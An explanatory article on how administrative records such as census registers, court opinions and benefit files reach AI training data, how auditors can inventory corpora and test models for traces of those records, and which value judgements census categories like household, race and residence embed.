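# Training frontier models on administrative records and auditing the values those records encode

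## What administrative records are and how they reach AI models

An administrative record is an entry that a public body or service makes about a person or a case to run a programme. Examples are a tax assessment, a hospital discharge code, a caseworker's note on a home visit and a decision to stop someone's housing benefit. None of these is made for research. The US Office of Management and Budget's definition, given in the National Academies' *Innovations in Federal Statistics* (2017), covers any data that government bodies collect for "program administration, regulatory, or law enforcement" purposes. The Office's examples include the earnings that states hold for unemployment insurance and the medical conditions behind Medicare payments.

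Developers already train AI models on some administrative records, and governments are under pressure to release more. The records contain facts about people as well as decisions about who counts, what someone is owed and who is at fault. Anyone who trains a model on them, or evaluates such a model, needs to know whether it has adopted those decisions along with the facts.

### Records, registers and microdata

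A programme has to keep a file on everyone it serves, so administrative records usually cover far more people than a survey can. In an example from the National Academies, the US national victimisation survey typically finds fewer than 800 victims of serious violent crime in a year, while the data that police forces submit cover hundreds of thousands. But the police data include only reported crimes. A police report is therefore a proxy for a crime, meaning a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing one wants to know. Administrative records can also leave people out without anyone knowing who is missing, and the way an office collects them can change over the years.

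A register is a set of records that an office keeps up to date. A population register covers every resident of a country. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Population registers*, the basic entries include date and place of birth, sex, citizenship and marital status, and links to other registers can add language, ethnicity, schooling and occupation. Officials use the register mainly for administrative purposes such as taxation, voting, military service, school places and police reference, and statistics are a secondary use.

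Unlike all of these, a census is a statistical collection, meant to describe a population rather than settle anyone's case. The UN Statistics Division's principles for population censuses ask for a separate entry on each individual, but a country can meet that requirement through interviews and forms, administrative registers, or a mixture. In 1981, Denmark held the first census built entirely from registers, according to *Guidelines on the Use of Registers and Administrative Data* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2018).

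Most countries still contact every household for their census, though more plan to rely on registers alone. In the UN Statistics Division's *Results from the Third UNSD Survey on the 2020 Round* (2025), which covers censuses from 2015 to 2024, 12 per cent of countries used only registers, 18 per cent combined registers with direct collection, and 69 per cent contacted every household. The share using only registers was 38 per cent in Europe and zero in Africa and Oceania. For the round around 2030, 24 per cent of countries plan to use only registers. New Zealand's government announced in June 2025 that it would scrap the five-yearly census form (RNZ, 2025). Its *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* provides for an annual census from 2030 based on administrative data, with an added sample survey. England and Wales, by contrast, looked set in June 2025 to keep a traditional census for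 2031.

A census figure may now come from a record in a benefit office. Of the 42 countries in the UN survey that used registers wholly or partly, 37 drew on a population register, 30 on social security registers, 20 on tax registers, 17 on health registers and 11 on border control records. In such a census, a person's recorded employment status can be whatever the employment office had on file.

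Statisticians use "microdata" to mean records of individual people, households or cases, as opposed to published totals or documents. Microdata are usually confidential. The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2023) explains that in the United States, only qualified researchers can use linked business data that include tax records, and only for approved projects in secure research centres. However, 31 countries in the UN survey made samples of census microdata available to all users, and another 31 made them available only to selected users under specific conditions.

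### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between these units, which are called weights. Training means changing the weights in response to data.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, and the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In symbols, the procedure looks for the weights θ that maximise

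Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}; θ),

where w_t is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gives it after seeing everything before it. Nothing in that sum measures whether the text is true or fair. Suppose that nine clinic letters in ten describe a missed appointment with the word "failed". The sum is then highest when the model gives "failed" a probability of about nine in ten at that point in the sentence. Whether a model that has picked up a wording also picks up the judgement in it is a separate question, and only experiments can answer it.

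Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice in answering questions or following instructions. Post-training supplies that practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main techniques: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, sometimes based on human ratings.

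People also use "fine-tuning" in a wider, everyday sense to mean taking a model someone else has built and training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A hospital or ministry can do this without the resources to build its own model.

The training stages use very different amounts of data. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the largest model, pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens, an intermediate stage of more carefully chosen data used about 1.9 trillion, and supervised fine-tuning used 330 billion.

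The stages have also become less distinct than their definitions suggest. The K2 Team put conversations and instruction-following examples into the intermediate stage, and about 10 trillion of the tokens in the pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software generated them. An auditor may therefore be unable to isolate the effect of human-written documents by studying a base model.

### Four routes from a record to a model

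Administrative records most often reach models through published documents. Court opinions, regulations, parliamentary proceedings and official reports sit on public websites and in open collections, and developers collect them for pretraining. The K2 Team's sources include FreeLaw, a collection of US court opinions, along with proceedings of the European Parliament and text from the US patent office. Not all of these documents are administrative records in the strict sense, since a regulation isn't about a particular person. But regulations set out the categories that officials apply to people, and a court opinion often repeats material from the records in the case, such as the arrest, the earlier convictions and the social worker's assessment. The K2 Team also remove personally identifiable information from their web crawls, which protects individuals but leaves in phrases like "non-compliant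 parent" that identify no one.

Confidential microdata do not normally reach the open web, so they get into a model only when someone with lawful access trains one on them. The result is usually an event-sequence model, which works on coded events in people's lives instead of ordinary text. Each person's life is represented as a sequence of codes for events such as a school certificate, a first job, a diagnosis or a period on sickness benefit, and the model learns to predict missing or future events. The best-known examples are Life2vec, trained on Danish registers, and Delphi-2M, trained on British health data.

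This kind of training depends on linking one person's entries across many offices. The Nordic countries can do this because their registers use a unified identification system. In the United States, the Census Bureau had to negotiate separately with every state for the records behind its database of jobs and employers. According to the National Academies, the initial negotiations took more than ten years.

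An agency can also fine-tune a general model on its own case files. The training examples might pair the facts of a case with the decision an official reached or the reasons a court gave. The model then learns to reproduce the judgement of that official or court, so even a fairly small set of files could have a considerable effect. Fine-tuning also carries a privacy risk. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the data may contain health records and other personal details, and that a model may learn patterns from them if nobody has cleaned the data properly. Public bodies are already acquiring their own models. According to Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* (2026), China's Supreme People's Court introduced its first legal language model, Faxin, in November 2024. That announcement does not establish which case files, if any, were used to train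 it.

The remaining route is the prompt, the text that a user gives a finished model. In *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), researchers gave a language model anonymised child welfare case notes, each with a goal from the family's service plan, to determine whether the note documented progress towards that goal. They used a local model to protect the families' privacy and set its temperature to 0.1, which makes a model pick its most probable words nearly every time. At the Canadian agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), caseworkers record everything related to a client in such notes, including internal discussions, services delivered and their own observations of the family.

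Pretraining, event-sequence training and fine-tuning all change a model's weights. A prompt does not, so a model that reads a case note in a prompt is not training on it. When the session ends the weights are what they were before. (If the operator stores the exchange and later fine-tunes on it, the record has entered training after all.)

A prompt can still reveal what a model has learned. Suppose a model is asked whether a father made progress, given a caseworker's note that he missed two of six parenting classes because his shifts changed. Unless the prompt defines progress, the model has to supply a standard, which it can only get from its training. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the use of a model as drawing on relevant parts of what it has learned. If two models receive the same note and instructions but consistently disagree about the father, the difference lies in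 the models. One answer from one model is weaker evidence of what it has learned, because the caseworker's wording also influences the answer. To separate the two influences, an auditor needs a paired test, in which two versions of a case differ in only one feature.

### Normative assumptions and the meanings of "bias"

When a woman misses an appointment at a job centre, one clerk might record that she "failed to attend" and another that she "could not attend". "Failed" makes the absence her fault and "could not" puts the cause outside her control, though neither clerk need know why she stayed away. Each entry contains a normative assumption, which is a judgement about what is normal, owed, blameworthy or worth counting that is built into a category, rule, label or wording. The assumption may be correct, for instance if she overslept and the clerk wrote "failed". There is also no obvious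 way to write the entry without one. "Did not attend" assigns no fault, but an office that records only those words has judged that the reason is not worth keeping.

People who notice something like this tend to call the record biased, but that word covers several problems that need different remedies.

Administrative records sometimes contain errors. Population registers, for example, can list people who have left and miss people who have arrived. According to UNECE, Germany ran a household sample survey to correct for both in its 2011 census. Such errors can be checked against the facts, and correcting them solves the problem.

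A record can be accurate even when the institution behind it was unfair. The US Social Security Act of 1935 excluded domestic and agricultural workers, a large percentage of whom were Black. A file showing that a farmhand had no coverage in 1938 would be accurate, and checking it would not remove the unfairness, which lies in the law. Unfairness can also cause errors later. The National Academies point out that the excluded workers were less likely to have Social Security numbers, so statisticians were more likely to make mistakes when linking their records from the earlier censuses. Such linking failures do not affect everyone equally. When researchers followed immigrant families forward from the 1940 census, they had a linking identifier for only about 70 per cent of the immigrants' children, and those children differed from the children without one.

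A record can also be accurate and involve no injustice, yet have a value built into its categories. The UN Statistics Division defines a household by the arrangements people make for food and other essentials of living. Registers record addresses but not who shares meals, so many countries with register-based censuses count everyone in the same dwelling as one household. Three lodgers in one dwelling who shop and cook separately are three households under the UN definition but one in these censuses. UNECE reports that counting by dwelling has little effect on the total number of private households but can have a larger effect on the number of one-person households, which matters to anyone planning services for people who live alone. An auditor who searches such data for errors will find nothing to correct, because the choice was made in the definition of a household.

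## Finding out which records a model was trained on

An auditor who suspects that a model has absorbed the assumptions of a court or benefits office first needs to know whether it was trained on anything that institution wrote. If the training corpus is open, meaning that anyone can download it, the auditor can count the institution's documents in it. The developers of the most capable models keep their corpora secret, so auditors of those models have to rely on short public statements and tests of the finished model.

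### Taking an inventory of an open corpus

The basic procedure is to list every source of government text, count the tokens by source and jurisdiction, date the documents, and note which courts and agencies are missing. This inventory can considerably change an auditor's understanding of what the model was trained on.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe an open dataset of about 2 trillion tokens, all of it out of copyright or openly licensed. One of its six collections, Open Government, has 407.07 billion tokens out of 1,998.65 billion, or 20.4 per cent of the whole. Adding up the counts for the individual sources gives this breakdown:

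| Origin | Main sources | Tokens (billions) | Share of Open Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Patent office, court opinions and filings, company reports to the markets regulator | 246.6 | 60.6% |
| European Union | Legislation, other official documents, public tenders | 104.4 | 25.7% |
| France | Administrative websites, documents from the financial regulator | 34.4 | 8.5% |
| International bodies | World Trade Organization and its predecessor, UN, OECD | 5.4 | 1.3% |
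| No source count | | 16.2 | 4.0% |

The US patent office accounts for 200.5 billion tokens, about half of the collection. Patent files are government documents, but they are mostly about inventions. The best places to look for records of arrests, evictions or custody disputes are the two collections of American court material, the Caselaw Access Project and CourtListener. They total 36.4 billion tokens, which is 9 per cent of Open Government and 1.8 per cent of the corpus. An auditor who reports that a fifth of the corpus is government text will mislead people unless the report also gives the share that is court text.

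The last row of the table shows the difference between the total of 407.07 billion tokens and the source counts, which add up to 390.9 billion. Langlais and colleagues list the proceedings of the European Parliament as a source but give no count for them, which may explain part of the difference. Showing a gap like this is better than spreading it across the other rows.

Dates are harder to establish. The Caselaw Access Project runs from 1658 to 2020, so a single total for "US court opinions" includes rulings from before the United States existed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) charts when the text in its open dataset was created, but omits the Caselaw Access Project from the chart because it lacks reliable creation dates. Opinions usually state the date of the decision, so an auditor can try to extract it from the text. Much of the older material comes from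 scanned books, so it would be wise to check a sample of the extracted dates by hand.

### Counting what the model actually saw

A corpus differs from the data a model is trained on because developers filter the text, then repeat some sources and use only part of others. Readers can measure this difference for the Common Pile because Kandpal and colleagues published the data sizes at each stage for their Comma models.

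The Common Pile contains about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including 6.7 million cases from the Caselaw Access Project and CourtListener. Case law makes up 1.0 per cent of the raw text by size. Filtering removes a lot of computer code and patents but hardly any court opinions, so case law's share rises to 4.2 per cent. In the main training mix for the first Comma model, its share falls to 1.9 per cent, or 19.4 billion of about 999 billion tokens.

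The final drop comes from the weights that the developers gave each source. They used the case law once, a quarter of the patents, and the record of British parliamentary debates six times. As a result, the debates supply about three-quarters as many tokens as the American case law, from about an eighth as much text. The developers set the weights by rule of thumb and weren't trying to balance jurisdictions or kinds of people. Kandpal and colleagues had trained a small model on each source separately, scored it on general benchmarks, and found that the amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality.

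Training ended with a short phase on about 37.5 billion tokens of selected text, none of it from a government or legal collection. About 184,000 court documents are in the raw version but not the filtered one. The filters for this source removed very short documents and ones that a classifier scored as toxic. A judge in a harassment case may have to quote the harassment, so an auditor should read a sample of the removed documents before assuming that the remaining opinions are typical.

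### Noting what is missing

The third large open collection, *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022), covers a wider range of agencies, and its gaps are more informative. It contains about 256GB of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources. Henderson, Krass and colleagues gathered it partly to argue that developers could learn from the law how to filter private and offensive material. CourtListener's opinions and filings make up about 149GB, and business contracts another 56GB.

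It also has about 840,000 decisions of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans denied disability or other benefits. These are much closer to ordinary administrative records than patents are. However, veterans who got what they asked for the first time have no reason to appeal, so every case in the set involves a veteran who wants more and a government arguing for the status quo.

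Applicants for Social Security disability benefits are missing for a different reason. Henderson and colleagues report that their applications, like immigration applications, are exempt from public scrutiny on privacy grounds. A case can still appear in the corpus if the applicant goes to court. For immigration, the corpus has about 2,200 decisions by the appeals board and the Attorney General, a tiny fraction of the number of veterans' cases. A model trained on this data would therefore see far more examples of how officials judge veterans' claims than of how they judge asylum claims.

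Other gaps have nothing to do with privacy. The main website for British and Irish judgments forbids storing copies of them, so Henderson and colleagues left them out. They collected American court filings only back to 2018 because CourtListener limits how fast anyone can download. An inventory should give the reason for each gap, because a later version of the dataset could fill one caused by a download limit or even a licence, but probably not one caused by a confidentiality rule.

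The three collections also overlap. Both Common Corpus and the Common Pile include the Caselaw Access Project, and all three draw on CourtListener. K2-Horizon's sources also include CourtListener opinions, under the name FreeLaw. A developer who combines the collections without removing duplicates will train on some opinions several times.

### What developers of closed models have to disclose

This counting isn't possible for the leading commercial models. Anthropic's description of the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was typical of the industry. It listed public web data, non-public data from third parties, work by contractors and labelling firms, conversations from users who had agreed, and data the company had generated itself. The third-party data could be a newspaper archive or a hospital's records.

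Court opinions are free, public and already cleaned up in several open datasets, so the big developers have probably used them. This is an inference from how easy the opinions are to get and use, and it can't show how many the developers used, from which courts, or how often each one appeared in training.

Two laws now require more disclosure. Since 2 August 2025, one of them, the European Union's AI Act, has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template, which has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the broad types of data. The second lists the sources under headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, and synthetic and other data. The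 third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

These headings classify data by how the developer obtained it, not by who wrote it, which is a problem for an auditor looking for administrative records. A court opinion could fall under public datasets, private datasets or scraped websites. Large providers have to name only the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by volume, so a small tribunal's website could easily go unmentioned. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that providers can disclose less about licensed data. A private agreement is also the most likely way for confidential records to reach a developer. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

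Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August the office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for organisations that build on other companies' models, which could help a public body that cannot get answers from its supplier. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

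California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data include personal information. A developer who answers yes to the last item could have trained on social media profiles or on social workers' files, and the law does not require a breakdown by institution or jurisdiction.

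### Testing a model when the data are secret

An auditor can also look for traces of the records in the model's answers. Majithia and Simperl (2024), in *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, tried two ways of doing this for British government data.

Their first question was how much worse language models would answer citizens' questions if they had never seen government websites. The direct way to find out would be to train the same model twice, with and without the websites, which is expensive and requires the original training data. Majithia and Simperl instead used "unlearning", a kind of fine-tuning in reverse. If L measures how badly a model predicts a text, and θ_t stands for the model's weights after t steps, each step aims for

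L(θ_{t+1}; target) > L(θ_t; target), while L(θ_{t+1}; safe) ≈ L(θ_t; safe).

The model gets steadily worse at predicting the target text and stays about as good at predicting everything else. The target text was 20 government web pages, mostly about Universal Credit (the main British working-age benefit), Child Benefit and disability support for children. All 20 had appeared in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use. The "safe" text came from a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law.

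They did this to five small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 8 billion weights. Before and after, they asked each model 18 questions about British welfare and one control question about US welfare. Majithia marked all 190 answers by hand against the government pages.

After unlearning, errors of knowledge rose by 42.6 per cent on average. Errors of grammar and formatting hardly increased, and answers to the control question did not get worse, so the procedure had not broken the models in general. Answers about mental health support for veterans were almost unaffected, while answers about how Universal Credit interacts with Child Benefit, or when high earners can claim, got much worse. Majithia and Simperl suspected that the models had learned about veterans' support from other websites. For each question, they counted how many of the first ten non-government Google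 results could answer it, and found that the more there were, the less the models' answers worsened.

This is decent evidence that the text of government websites matters to small models, especially on obscure rules. The 42.6 per cent figure needs more caution. Unlearning pushes the model away from certain statements, wherever it learned them. If a model had picked up the Child Benefit rules from a charity's website, training it to forget the government's wording might still damage that knowledge, and the loss would look like evidence that it had learned the rules from the government. The result also comes from one person's marking of a few questions, and it covers only facts, not any judgements the models may have picked up with them.

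The second test covered data.gov.uk, where the British government publishes its open datasets. Majithia and Simperl prompted models to complete statistics from five datasets on the site, such as the rate of police stop and search per 1,000 Black people, which was 52.6 in England and Wales in 2020/21. The models almost never completed the statistics correctly, and the researchers concluded that the site is not a data provider for AI.

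The models' failure to give the obscure numbers doesn't show that they never saw them. The researchers also asked for the Bank of England's interest rate and the population of the United Kingdom, which are all over the internet, and only the Llama models ever got those right. Success on this kind of test is much more informative than failure, because a model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage has almost certainly seen it, while a model that doesn't may have read the passage without memorising it.

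Other evidence suggests that the conclusion may be roughly right. Web crawlers collect ordinary pages more easily than files that people have to download. Langlais and colleagues compared the whole of Common Corpus, not just its government text, with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, a popular dataset of crawled web text, and found that fewer than 2 per cent of pages overlapped. Even where the two drew on the same collections, Common Corpus concentrated on large sets of PDFs, while general crawlers mostly pick up web pages, such as a scientific paper's abstract rather than the paper itself. If official documents follow the same pattern, a closed model trained mainly on the web was exposed to more of what governments tell the public than of the files where they keep the details.

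### Confidential microdata and US policy

There is no public evidence that any frontier laboratory, meaning a company that builds the most capable general models, has trained on confidential government microdata. The usual access rules make accidental training on such data unlikely. But the disclosure laws would not necessarily reveal it, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, gained access to sensitive databases at several federal agencies. Elon Musk, the team's public face, also owned the AI company xAI, and critics feared that the records could be used to train its models. The White House denied that this was happening. Neither the access nor the denial establishes whether anyone trained a model on the records. Logs of what staff copied and where they sent it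 would be far better evidence.

The US government wants developers to use more of its data openly. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (March 2026) asks Congress to pay for making "federal datasets" available to industry and academia in formats suitable for training AI. The one-sentence request does not specify whether this covers only data that are already public.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Ted Budd (Republican) and Andy Kim (Democrat), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for preparing open government data for AI. The President would then require every federal agency to adopt them. The standards would define "AI-ready" according to the needs of AI developers. They would also cover documentation, where an agency could explain how it defines a household or a disability, though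 the bill doesn't require that.

Most of the bill concerns data that are already open, and it calls for protecting individual privacy in those data as far as practicable. It would also have the institute identify other federal data that agencies should make available for AI development, or recommend ways to identify them. This clause has no privacy condition, though existing privacy law would still apply, and identifying a dataset would not by itself release it. How agencies interpret the clause could affect whether confidential records one day reach commercial developers. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* describes a House bill that would take a softer approach, with voluntary guidelines.

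### Foresight and the limits of permission

The best-known dispute over training on confidential records comes from England and involves no frontier laboratory. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built a model called Foresight to predict the next events in a patient's medical history. In 2025 they were training a version on de-identified National Health Service records of about 57 million people, roughly the whole population of England. The records stayed inside a secure computing environment run by NHS England, which oversees the service.

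Some of those records came from family doctors, who had shared them for research on COVID-19. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represent those doctors, said nobody had told them the data would train an AI model. In June 2025 NHS England paused the project.

There was a case for the project because the researchers had presented the pilot as COVID-19 research, the records had no names, and no company received a copy. Those safeguards count for a lot if the only question is whether strangers could read someone's medical history. But the doctors, who are legally responsible for their patients' records, objected because they had agreed to release them in an emergency for a particular purpose. A model that learns from whole medical histories can serve many purposes, and it is hard to say which of them "research on COVID-19" covers.

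Training also makes permission harder to withdraw. An office can delete a patient's row from a database, but a model's weights contain no equivalent row to delete. Unlearning of the kind Majithia and Simperl used makes a model worse at reproducing a text, but it doesn't prove that the text no longer influences the model. What the permission covers should therefore be settled before training starts. For microdata, the inventory should include why each office collected its records, what further uses it agreed to, and who had the authority to agree.

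## Reading a record for its assumptions, with the census as the example

An inventory lists where a model's training data came from. Finding the judgements in those records requires reading their definitions, form layouts and editing rules, because most normative assumptions are there rather than in openly prejudiced language. The census is good practice because its rules are public and people have fought over them for two centuries. The same questions work on administrative records such as benefits files.

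### Six questions to ask of a record

Four works on classification explain why such a reading is needed. In *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993), the statistician and historian Alain Desrosières argued that people must agree to treat different cases as equivalent before they can count them. This agreement is a convention, but once institutions rely on it, the numbers become stable enough to govern with. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that officials simplify a society so that they can tax, conscript and police it, and that the simplification can then reshape the society. Permanent surnames, for instance, spread partly because officials needed to tell people apart.

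Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that every category favours one point of view and silences another, and that people stop noticing a classification once their work depends on it. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in "Making Up People" (1986) that people react to being classified, and may change so much that the classification has to change too. He later called this a looping effect.

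None of these authors wrote a checklist for auditors, but their arguments suggest six questions:

1. What is the unit: a person, a household, an address, a case, a visit?
2. Which categories are allowed, and what happens to an answer that fits none of them?
3. What event creates an entry?
4. Who is missing?
5. What does the recorded quantity stand in for? (An arrest often stands in for an offence, and the cost of someone's care for how ill they are.)
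6. Who can contest the entry?

The data rarely contain the answers, so an auditor has to look in the blank form, the instructions to staff and the editing rules. It makes sense to ask for these along with the records.

### Households and householders

The US Census Bureau defines a household as everyone who occupies a housing unit. One of these people is the "householder", normally someone who owns or rents the home, and the Bureau records everyone else by their relationship to that person. Until 1980 it used the term "head of household", and it did not classify a married woman as the head if her husband lived with her.

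The new term removed that rule, but the census still records each person by their relationship to one member of the household. Suppose a woman lives with her adult daughter, the daughter's boyfriend and the couple's baby. If the woman is the householder, the record shows a daughter, a grandchild and a nonrelative. If the daughter is the householder, it shows a mother, a child and an unmarried partner. The baby's father is therefore recorded as a nonrelative or a partner depending on whose name is on the lease.

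The Bureau defines a family as the householder and anyone related to the householder by birth, marriage or adoption. An unmarried couple living alone is therefore a "nonfamily household", however long they have lived together. Someone who trains a model to predict poverty, for example, from "family" status should know this definition.

### Changing answers that do not fit

In 1990 the Census Bureau added "unmarried partner" to the list of relationships. Some same-sex couples described themselves as married, though no state then let them marry, and the Bureau treated these answers as mistakes. In most cases its editing procedure changed the recorded sex of one partner, so the couple appeared as husband and wife. In 2000 the Bureau kept the recorded sex and changed the relationship to "unmarried partner". By then the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 had defined marriage for federal purposes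 as the union of a man and a woman.

The published number of same-sex couples rose from about 145,000 in 1990 to about 594,000 in 2000. The change in editing caused part of this rise, and the Bureau warned that the two figures were not comparable. A reader who has only the totals could easily attribute the whole rise to social change.

The editors did have to deal with mistaken answers. There were more than 54 million married couples in 2000, so if one in 500 had ticked the wrong box for one partner's sex, the errors would have created more than 100,000 same-sex couples who did not exist. The Bureau first counted about 902,000 same-sex couples in 2010, then lowered its preferred estimate to about 646,000 after comparing people's first names with their recorded sex. But the 1990 procedure settled every doubtful case by assuming that same-sex spouses could not exist, so the results could not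 show any.

Census microdata usually include flags for values that the Bureau has changed or filled in. Developers who discard these flags to save space lose the best evidence of what the editors assumed. The 2020 form had separate boxes for "opposite-sex" and "same-sex" partners, so an editor needed to guess only when a couple gave two inconsistent answers.

### Race and ethnicity

The US census has recorded race since 1790, but the categories have changed repeatedly. *Assessing Availability and Quality of Administrative Records*, by the Asian American civil rights organisation Advancing Justice – AAJC, traces the history of the Asian categories. The census first counted Chinese people in 1860, and only in California. In 1920 it added Koreans, Filipinos and Indians, but it labelled Indians "Hindu", so a Sikh farmer from Punjab was recorded under a religion that wasn't his. Both "Hindu" and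 "Korean" had disappeared by 1950, and "Korean" returned in 1970.

Hacking's looping effect is visible here. Activists coined the term "Asian American" in 1968, and AAJC suggests this may have encouraged the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to create an "Asian or Pacific Islander" category in its 1977 standard for the whole federal government. OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) then split that category in two.

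The latest revision, by OMB (2024), made three main changes. Agencies must now ask about race and ethnicity in a single question that allows several answers, instead of asking separately whether someone is Hispanic. "Middle Eastern or North African" is now a separate category from "White". Agencies must also collect data on more detailed groups unless they obtain an exemption.

The single question was mainly a response to Latinos who did not see themselves in the old race categories and chose "Some other race", according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Those answers made the data less useful for enforcing anti-discrimination laws. Some researchers object that the new question could blur the difference between race and ethnicity and hide Afro-Latinos in the statistics.

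The 2024 standard is still in force, but agencies have little reason to hurry. OMB (2025) moved the deadline for compliance from March to September 2029. DC Sociological Society's *OMB Postpones SPD 15 Data on Race and Ethnicity Implementation* (2026) reports that the deadline for agencies' plans has been postponed twice and is now March 2027. In May 2026 the Census Bureau stopped its plans to add the new question to its largest survey in 2027. Some other agencies have already changed their forms. For several years, then, the same Lebanese American may be "White" in one federal dataset and "Middle Eastern or North African" in another, and a developer who merges the two will create a difference that comes only from the forms.

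The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a proposed rule published in September, would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census. The Bureau argues that the constitutional purpose of the census is to share out seats in Congress, and that "immaterial personal characteristics" should not distort the count. Civil rights advocates reply that courts and agencies need the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Asking these questions and leaving them out both involve a judgement about what is worth counting.

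### Where a person lives

American censuses count people at their "usual residence", a principle that goes back to the Census Act of 1790. In 2020 this generally meant the place where someone lived and slept most of the time. Applying the rule to people who are away from home takes judgment as well as facts.

Before 1970, federal personnel stationed overseas did not count towards any state's seats in Congress, except in the 1900 census. During the Vietnam War, the Census Bureau began assigning overseas troops to the home state they had declared when they joined up. It extended the practice to the Defense Department's overseas civilian employees in 1990, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1992. The court reasoned that usual residence could include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place".

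A prisoner might also have an enduring tie to a place outside the prison, but the Bureau counts prisoners at the prison. Kajstura (2026), of the Prison Policy Initiative, a group that campaigns against the practice, points out that 42 per cent of people released from state prisons in 2018 had served less than a year. Nearly three-quarters of prisoners move between facilities before they go home, and the average stay in a local jail is 23 days.

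The practice affects political power because states draw electoral districts from census counts. Suppose every district must have 10,000 people, and one district includes a prison with 5,000 inmates, who in nearly all states cannot vote. The other 5,000 residents of that district then have as much representation as 10,000 people elsewhere. Nearly half of Americans now live somewhere that has taken steps to fix this, usually by counting prisoners at their home addresses when drawing districts.

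Counting prisoners where they are held also affects descriptions of places. Prisoners can make up more than half of a small town's census population, so a model that has learned the town's racial make-up or average age from the census has partly learned about the inmates. Mistakes can make this worse. The Prison Policy Initiative reports that in 2020 the Bureau misreported the race of inmates at Angola, a large Louisiana prison where less than a quarter of the population was white. The Bureau also counted nobody at a New York prison that held about 300 people, and put roughly the same number in a state forest.

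There are practical reasons to count people where they are. The National Academies' *Once, Only Once, and in the Right Place* (2006) notes that residence rules have to guide the wording of the form, field operations and the training of temporary staff. A prison has a list of its inmates, but it may not have a good home address for each of them, and some have no home. These are reasons to accept the rule as a workable convention, but they don't make the prison a better description of where someone belongs.

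The 2026 proposal would still count prisoners at their facility but change the rule for most other people. According to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), usual residence would become the place where a person "lawfully" spent the most days between 3 January and 1 April of the census year, with tax records as supporting evidence. Noncitizens without permanent residence (a green card) would not count towards a state's seats. The old rule placed people by where they slept, but the new one would also require officials to decide whether they had a right to sleep there. Tax records are also weak evidence of residence for people who earn too little to file.

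The public filed nearly 150,000 comments before the 2 November 2026 deadline, and most opposed the proposal, though 45 House Republicans wrote in support. The rule is not final. The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics for 2030 by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the changes.

### Who is missing, and what that does to a rate

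One member of a household usually answers the census for everyone, and if nobody answers, a neighbour or landlord may do it. AAJC estimates that someone else supplied the information for more than 60 per cent of people in 2020. This follows from the average household size of 2.53, since one person answering for each household leaves an average of 1.53 people described by someone else. A person's recorded race may therefore show how their father or landlord sees them.

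The Bureau checks its count with a Post-Enumeration Survey, which interviews a separate sample of households and looks for the same people in the census. If C is the number of people in the census, S the number in the survey and M the number in both, the estimated true population is

N = (C × S) / M.

Suppose the survey finds 500 people in an area, and 475 of them are in the census. The census has presumably counted 95 per cent of everyone there, so a count of 950 implies a true population of 950 × 500 / 475 = 1,000. In practice the Bureau first removes duplicates and other bad entries from the census count. The method also assumes that being in the census does not affect the chance of being in the survey. People who avoid officials tend to avoid both, which makes the estimate too low.

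The Bureau published these results for 2020:

| Group | Net error in the 2020 census |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 5.64% undercount |
| Hispanic | 4.99% undercount |
| Black | 3.30% undercount |
| Children under five | 2.79% undercount |
| Non-Hispanic White | 1.64% overcount |
| Asian | 2.62% overcount |
| Whole population | 0.24% undercount (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

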